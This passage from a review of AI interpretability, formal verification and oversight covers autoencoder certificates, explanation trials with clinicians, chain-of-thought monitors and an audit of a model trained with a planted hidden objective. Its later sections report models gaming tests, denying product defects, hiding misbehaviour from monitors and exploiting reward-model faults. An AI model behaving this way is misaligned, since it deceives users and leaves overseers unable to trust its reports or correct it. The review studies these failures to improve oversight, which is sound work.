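| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 13 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 11 | 4 | 7 |

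Ladner and Althoff's statement that almost all the leading features change is true only of GPT-2's autoencoder. For most of the other autoencoders, rewording the whole sentence replaced half or more of the leading features in the worst layer and somewhat fewer in the average layer. That is still too unstable for an auditor to rely on. These figures also cover only the rewordings that were tried, and others could replace more features.

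Ladner and Althoff tried to prove a bound that would also cover rewordings nobody had tried. For each sentence, they tried to show that the model's layer and the stand-in differed by at most δ throughout a region of possible internal activity around it. They joined the two into a single network that outputs the difference between them, then ran an ordinary verifier on it. A search for bad cases gave a lower bound on the largest difference, and the verifier gave an upper bound.

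For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the gap was provably below 1. Rewording a sentence could change the model's own activity by a similar amount, so the stand-in's error may be as large as the change it is supposed to explain. The gap was larger in later layers. The verifier's looseness cannot account for all of this increase, because the lower bound on the gap rose as well as the upper bound.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 6 with the verifier's bound included in the training. The certified gap fell by about 90%. The retrained autoencoder also used 81% fewer features at a time, which makes it easier to interpret. Yet they could prove for only two or three of the 20 leading features that the feature would survive every rewording in the region. The true number may be higher, since the proof gives only a minimum.

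Some of this instability may come from GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-word rewordings. A faithful explanation should change when the model's predictions do. A stand-in that always showed the same harmless features would be stable but useless. An auditor therefore needs evidence both that the stand-in's features are stable and that it stays close to the model.

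Each certificate covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff drew each region around activity recorded at that layer, because the verifier could not track the full range of rewordings from the start of the model. To join the certificates, they would have to show that every output of one part of the model falls inside the region certified for the next. In one test at layer 6, the certified region was about five times too small for this. Even if they succeed, the stand-in may have no feature for some dangerous idea, and then nothing on the auditor's list would reveal it.

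### Proofs about one decision

Proof is easier when the explanation concerns a single decision and small changes to its input. A method called VeriX looks for a set of input features such that, while they stay the same, no change to the others within a set limit can alter the output. For a pump that takes in the past day's 288 readings, the explanation might be that the dose stays between 3 and 5 units as long as the last two readings stay the same, even if each of the other 286 is off by up to 20. This explanation is itself a bound, unlike "because glucose is 180", but it covers only inputs close to the ones used for that decision.

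Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that some mistakes matter much more than others. A car that reads a stop sign as "no passing" is less dangerous than one that reads it as a 60 km/h limit. With their method, ViTaX, the user names the dangerous answer. The program ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the network's score for that answer, then looks for the longest run from the top of the ranking that can all change by a set amount without the dangerous answer winning. A run passes if

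lowest possible score of the correct answer > highest possible score of the dangerous answer.

The program finds the run by repeated halving. In an example with 16 features, the check fails with all 16, fails with 8, passes with 4, fails with 6 and passes with 5. The explanation is that the sign would still not read as 60 km/h even if the five most sensitive features changed.

On traffic signs, ViTaX took about 47 seconds per image and picked out 31 features on average, while VeriX took nearly 26 minutes and picked out 765. Much of the difference arises because ViTaX rules out only one wrong answer, while VeriX rules out all of them. The ViTaX proof also assumes that the remaining pixels do not change, so it would not apply if a sticker covered some of them too.

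Verifiers can also check explanations of a network's internal parts. A circuit is a set of components that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour. They usually test it by fixing all the other components at constant values and checking whether the output stays nearly the same on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead proved that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's throughout small regions around chosen inputs. Their program starts with the whole network and removes a component only if the verifier can still prove this without it.

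On four small vision tasks, circuits found by sampling agreed with the network throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proved circuits agreed in all cases, as they had to by construction, and were only slightly larger. But they took a long time to find, more than 16 minutes for the traffic-sign network, compared with about a tenth of a second by sampling.

A network can have more than one provably faithful explanation. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, whose output always equals x₂. One component passes on x₂, so it is a faithful circuit by itself. Two other components compute x₁ and whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. The output stage combines these to recover x₂, so the pair is also faithful for every input, and it needs both components. Either circuit is enough to bound the output, but someone who wants to repair the network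 needs to know about both, since disabling one may leave the other working.

### What attribution scores leave open

Most explanations of single decisions come with no proof. Attribution methods score each input feature by its contribution to the output. In many of these methods, the scores must add up to the difference between this output and the output for a baseline input. Suppose the pump's only input is glucose, and the baseline is a reading of 100, at which the dose is zero. At 180 the dose is 4 units, so glucose must get a score of 4. The score would be the same whether a reading of 190 produced 4.5 units, 11 units or none.

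Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods whose scores add up in this way and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores. These include the popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For reasonably flexible kinds of model, such scores can fail to beat random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. A user can answer that question directly by changing the feature and running the model again.

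Despite the theorem, attribution scores may still suggest what to test, as they did for the ventilator model. But they do not bound what the system will do on any other input, so a safety case that relies on them for such a bound needs separate evidence.

### Estimating instead of proving

Worst-case proofs can fail because small errors might all point the same way. One response is to assume that the errors do not do this unless there is a reason to think they do. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on this idea for several years. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the basic rule of presuming that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument that they are not. The result is an estimate that may be wrong, so it is weaker than a bound.

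In return, it might reach failures that testing cannot. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by running the system at random would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the chance of each of the three conditions separately. This reduction comes entirely from understanding the system's structure. If that understanding is wrong and one hidden cause produces all three conditions, the true chance of them occurring together is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

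ARC does not expect people to read these explanations. An explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as hard to follow, because its reader is a program that turns it into an estimate. ARC wants this program to do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. In the time that N samples take, the requirement is roughly

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the output / N.

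ARC reached a first milestone in 2026 with *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. The method tracks how the spread of possible values changes from layer to layer. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could sometimes estimate the chance of an event 100 times rarer than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

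These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates the kind of structure that makes the presumption of independence fail, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. An outside critique, *ARC's research agenda*, lists what else the plan needs, including a way to handle the inputs a system meets in real use and a mathematically precise score for good and bad outputs. Defining that score is the specification problem, which supporters of proof also face.

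Such estimates are also difficult to use as safety evidence because the arguments behind them can be cherry-picked. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes cases where this keeps the estimate from settling on a reasonable value. A company that wanted a low estimate could point out every dependence that lowers it and leave out those that raise it. The result would be misleading even if every argument were sound.

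### Proving that something is absent

Some of the most important safety claims are about what a system lacks, such as "this model has no hidden objective". Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, examined 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments and found that many call for evidence to support such claims. They checked the original legal text for only four and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Developers mostly supply behavioural tests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these tests can show that a model has a capability or put a limit on how biased it is. But a model that conceals an objective whenever it is tested produces the same test results as a model with no hidden objective.

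Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that any model with one would behave perfectly in tests. The chance is still 10% after the model passes any number of tests. A real model with a hidden objective might fail some tests, so passing them does provide some evidence against one, but nobody can say how much without knowing how likely such a model is to pass.

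Evidence from inside the network could be stronger. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught at least 95% of deceptive answers and raised a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If a check for hidden objectives worked equally well, a clean result would reduce the chance that the model has one from 10% to about 0.6%. If the check could detect only half of the kinds of hidden objective that might exist, the chance would be about 5.6%. Testing the check on known examples cannot show what share of the unknown kinds it would detect.

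A proof that a network has no hidden objective would have to cover the parts of the network that nobody has explained, which is where such an objective is most likely to be. The 95.3% bound for the largest-of-four models left 4.7% of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 790,000, unaccounted for, and a hidden objective might affect only one of them. Nobody has defined an objective precisely enough for a verifier to search for one, so "no hidden objective" is also not yet a specification.

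Seth and Sankarapu therefore conclude that interpretability is needed for such claims but cannot yet establish them on its own. They propose a trial in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a classifier that detects the relevant behaviour, an experiment that disables the components thought to produce it, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three on secure hardware and publish the result, even if it was a failure.

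They admit that standard internal tests might make weak claims look rigorous, and they hope that agreement between the three will guard against this. Agreement would help less if all three were wrong for the same reason, such as relying on the same unrepresentative examples. The trial is also limited to claims that a verifier can check on examples, such as "the model reliably refuses this kind of request". It would provide useful experience but would not test whether the model has a hidden objective.

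An outside limit can make some hidden objectives less dangerous without detecting them. The clamp on the insulin pump, for example, limits the dose whatever the controller is trying to do. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the laws often concern the model itself, which an outside limit doesn't address. But they say that if internal evidence cannot be made reproducible, regulators should ask developers to support narrower claims. A regulator of insulin pumps could replace the requirement that the controller have no hidden objective with a requirement that no dose exceed 10 units, which the manufacturer can prove.

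## Whether explanations help people and monitors catch unsafe behaviour

An explanation that provides no safety guarantee could still make the insulin pump safer if it helped a nurse or a second program stop more of the harmful doses that the 10-unit limit allows, such as 8 units at a glucose reading of 70.

Most trials of explanations measure how often people make the right decision overall, which can hide what happens to the dangerous errors. Suppose a nurse reviews 1,000 proposed doses, of which 20 are harmful. Without explanations, she approves 90% of the good doses and 40% of the harmful ones. With explanations, she approves 95% of the good doses and 50% of the harmful ones. Her correct decisions rise from 894 to 941, but patients receive 10 harmful doses instead of 8. (These numbers are invented.)

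### More agreement, right or wrong

In early trials, people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. But as Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the AI in those trials was usually much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people defer to the AI would therefore have looked helpful. In one trial, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

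Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation: highlighted text for the reviews, or a short written argument for the logic questions.

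On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the book reviews or the logic questions either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

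Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, because they still had to find the right answer. An overseer who only has to stop a harmful dose has an easier job. For example, a nurse who doubts that 8 units of insulin is safe at a glucose reading of 70 can hold the dose and call a doctor without knowing the right dose.

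### Heat maps that showed the fault

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested in 2023 whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician was meant to see three cases with advice from a reasonably accurate model and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model.

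Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The advice changed this as follows, in percentage points:

| Advice | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and even that could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit. The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect, but a hospital could not rely on one.

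The heat maps did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an X-ray of a patient who did not have pneumonia. The map highlighted the patient's bones because the model was responding to signs of age, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Doctors could reject the asthma rule more easily because it was a statement about asthma that they knew to be dangerous. A heat map only highlights parts of the image, so to catch the fault a clinician has to question why bones would matter in diagnosing a lung infection, and then distrust the model's answer.

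### Trials from 2025 and 2026

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. They worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the model's training. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and practice might also account for it, since everyone saw the explanations last. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

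Individual clinicians varied widely around this average. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who said they found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit. Anyone whose safety case relies on clinicians to catch errors would need to specify which clinicians.

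Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answers. They recruited high school graduates, in five groups of 25, to judge a language model's answers to very hard exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry. Each participant saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement. The precision and recall figures in the paper imply these results:

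| What the group saw with each answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones. This result is more favourable to the reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it was persuasive but not informative. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation.

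To stop unsafe behaviour, people have to reject wrong answers, and the reasoning did not help them do that. Showing arguments on both sides looks more promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the six-point gain could easily be due to chance. The experiment is worth repeating with several hundred people in each group.

People may do better when they can compare an explanation with the evidence behind it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested an AI fact-checker whose explanations picked out the relevant evidence and described how it led to the verdict or the level of certainty. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong verdicts more than people who saw no explanation. Earlier fact-checking studies found that explanations that gave general summaries could mislead people. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which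 appears to describe the same experiment, one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. But an explanation can quote real evidence selectively, and readers who see only the quoted parts cannot detect this.

### Why people rely on a system too much

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when the person would have done better without it. Distrusting every answer would prevent this but also lose the good advice. People need to overrule the system's wrong answers and follow the rest.

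*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests how explanations can worsen over-reliance. An explanation reduces a complicated situation to a few cues that fit the system's answer, and the reader then looks for more signs that fit. A reader short of time may never consider another answer. If the pump's display shows "8 units because the patient has just eaten", a busy nurse may look for the lunch tray and forget to check the reading.

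Making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's can reduce over-reliance, but it takes time, and nobody could do it for a pump that doses every five minutes. Warnings may also help, judging by the title of *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Relevant explanations, signs of how confident the AI was and feedback on its performance all contributed to this. But three of the 11 studies also reported problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were in a hurry. Another review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, compared four commonly studied factors, including explainability, and found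 that the most consistent influences were whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI.

The trials suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when readers can check them against something, such as the evidence, their own earlier answer or a mistake they can see. Explanations help least when the reader knows less than the system, which is also when people most want them.

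### The British regulator's workshop

In March 2025 Britain's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, held an online workshop on explainability as part of AI Airlock, a programme for trying out AI medical devices under its supervision. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes how experts from the health service, industry, universities and government discussed OncoFlow, a tool that reads cancer patients' records and suggests treatments from clinical guidelines. They considered three ways to explain its suggestions: a written statement of how the tool works, a step-by-step account of its reasoning, and charts showing which details mattered most. Although the MHRA called the workshop a simulation, it was a discussion and did not measure whether explanations help anyone catch errors.

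They agreed that doctors, patients, developers and regulators need different explanations. They also worried that too much detail could overwhelm people, that too little could lead to blind trust, and that clinicians might doubt their own judgement when they overrule an AI. Some pointed out that the methods behind the charts rely on models that need explaining too. The report recommends testing explanation tools carefully with the people who will use them.

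The OncoFlow team also surveyed 16 clinicians, as reported in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Twelve rated understanding an AI's reasoning as extremely important, and only one was comfortable accepting a recommendation without reasons. These answers show that clinicians want explanations, but not whether explanations would help them catch more mistakes.

Another project in the programme found over-reliance without using explanations. Its dashboard tracked how often staff agreed with an AI tool, along with changes in the tool's inputs and outputs. In a trial of 180 reports at two hospital sites, the dashboard revealed a pattern of over-reliance at one site, where tiredness, time pressure, distraction and level of experience all contributed. High agreement alone doesn't prove over-reliance, since the AI may be right, but a hospital can investigate a suspicious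 pattern. It can also collect these figures without giving staff more to read.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for signs that it is malfunctioning, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

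These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover.

Article 14 requires the right abilities, but it doesn't specify how well overseers must perform or how to measure their performance. A manufacturer could give a nurse a heat map, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and she might still approve half of the harmful doses. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* argues that a law which relies on human oversight should also set the conditions for it to work, but adds that those conditions are not yet clear from research.

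Critics raise a similar objection to legal requirements for explanations. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) points out that even the best methods often produce wrong or misleading explanations, and warns that regulation could become a "box-ticking" exercise. A company could comply by supplying an explanation that leaves people more confident in the system than they should be. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, also sees a tension between the need for meaningful explanations and the risks they create.

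Regulators could ask for a test of whether people use the content of the explanations they read. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for doctors who adjust insulin doses. The explanations were secretly shuffled so that each factor appeared with another factor's contribution, while the AI's recommended doses stayed the same. If doctors trusted a dose just as much with a shuffled explanation as with the real one, the explanation would be reassuring them without informing them. A similar test could include some harmful doses and count how many the doctors stop.

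### One model reading another's reasoning

A second AI model can read a page of reasoning every five minutes, which no nurse can do. A developer gives this model, called a monitor, a description of the behaviour to look for. The monitor reads the first model's chain of thought, often with the original request and the proposed action, and gives a verdict or a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system can block the action or send it to a person. Lowering the threshold catches more bad actions but causes more false alarms.

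Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning can detect a given kind of behaviour. It requires less than faithfulness, because the text can omit most of what caused an action and still contain a sentence that reveals the behaviour. For example, if the pump's model wrote that its limit applies only to single doses, a monitor could stop the second dose even if the rest of the text was invented. The hint tests show that models often leave out things that influenced them, so a monitor cannot read about those influences. But Anwar and colleagues note that monitors often do substantially better with the reasoning than without it.

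In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile, because nothing ensures that future models will keep reasoning in text that people can read. Training usually rewards the final result, so the text could drift away from ordinary language if that improved results. If developers reward reasoning for looking good, it may reveal less. Future models might also do most of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

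### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues' training method rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. The first had learned to write shorter reasoning, which takes less computing time but omits information. On a set of science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability, as scored by an AI judge, and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

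The other two models misbehaved and tended to hide it. One wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed others, and the other worked in customer support and denied that products had defects. The last column below comes from multiplying the rate of misbehaviour by the share that the monitor missed:

| Model | Rate of misbehaviour | Share the monitor caught | Misbehaviour that got past, out of all cases |
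|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Programming, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

False alarms in the programming test rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The models also misbehaved much less, although the training gave them no signal about which behaviour was bad. In the programming test, the model moved towards kinds of reasoning that already led it to write correct programs. Simply rewarding longer reasoning worked much less well, with the monitor catching only 3.9% of the cheating.

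Without the method's penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating in the programming test but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of 10,000 programs, and the monitor performs as it did after the training. It would catch about 37 of the 100 cheating programs and raise about 386 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. People who check the alarms might soon stop taking them seriously.

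Anwar and colleagues also applied the training to models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, one monitor read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its accuracy rose from 64–68% to 70–75%, averaged over safe and unsafe responses so that guessing would score 50%. Such a monitor would still make many mistakes if it worked alone, and the gains may not last through further training.

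### When the monitor misjudges what it reads

Anwar and colleagues describe three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit the relevant information, it may state the information in a form that nobody can follow, or the monitor may read a clear statement and reach the wrong verdict. Their training mainly addresses missing information. Li and colleagues found a monitor that had all the information it needed and still judged badly.

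In an experiment on computer security, researchers found some evidence that a model's stated reasoning was connected to its verdicts. They then asked a jury of three language models to grade that reasoning as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They gave the jury the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. The jury's grades matched those of human experts in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have matched in 53%. Across the three models whose reasoning it graded, the jury marked only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

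In one case, the jury accepted a coherent but technically wrong argument from the model that certain characters in a piece of text would make a program set aside too little memory. Stricter instructions made the jury reject almost everything. The task was possible, since an independent expert who saw the same material agreed moderately well with the original human grades. More faithful reasoning would not have fixed this monitor.

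The case study on hints from authority had the opposite result. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases, including 11 in which a model had switched to a wrong answer after a hint. But the researchers could not establish whether the reasoning was faithful, and the monitor may not have needed it, since a rule based only on the final answer also classified every case correctly. Even if the 11 switched answers were a random sample, catching all of them would only support the claim that the monitor misses at most 24% of such answers.

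Li and colleagues therefore want anyone who makes a claim about monitoring to state which text the monitor reads, what it is meant to detect, and which links between the computation, the text and the monitor's verdict they have tested. Stronger models, including some released since the study, will probably make better monitors. But once monitors are better than people, agreement with people will no longer show that a monitor is right. Researchers could instead test a monitor that reports a security flaw by running the attack it describes.

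### Searching for a planted objective

An auditor has more time than a nurse or a monitor, and can look inside the model as well as read its output. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested what auditors can find. They trained a language model on documents about invented faults in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these faults. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

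Four teams who did not know about this aim had three days to investigate the model. The three teams that discovered it had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

The successful teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, searching its training data, and using sparse autoencoders to look for revealing features. The experiment shows that interpretability tools can contribute to an audit, but not how much they add, because the teams that had them could also search training documents that described the faults in plain English. The tools might be more useful to an outside auditor who has the weights but not the training data. Such an auditor could search for features related to ideas like flattery or reward, then test whether those features affect the model's answers.

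A real hidden objective might be harder to find. It could arise without any document that describes it, and auditors of an ordinary model would have less reason to keep looking than participants in an exercise. The experiment also involved only one model, so it cannot show how often auditors would succeed with others, or how often they would report a hidden objective in a model that had none. The fourth team did not find the hidden objective, so a developer with only that team's report would have had no warning.
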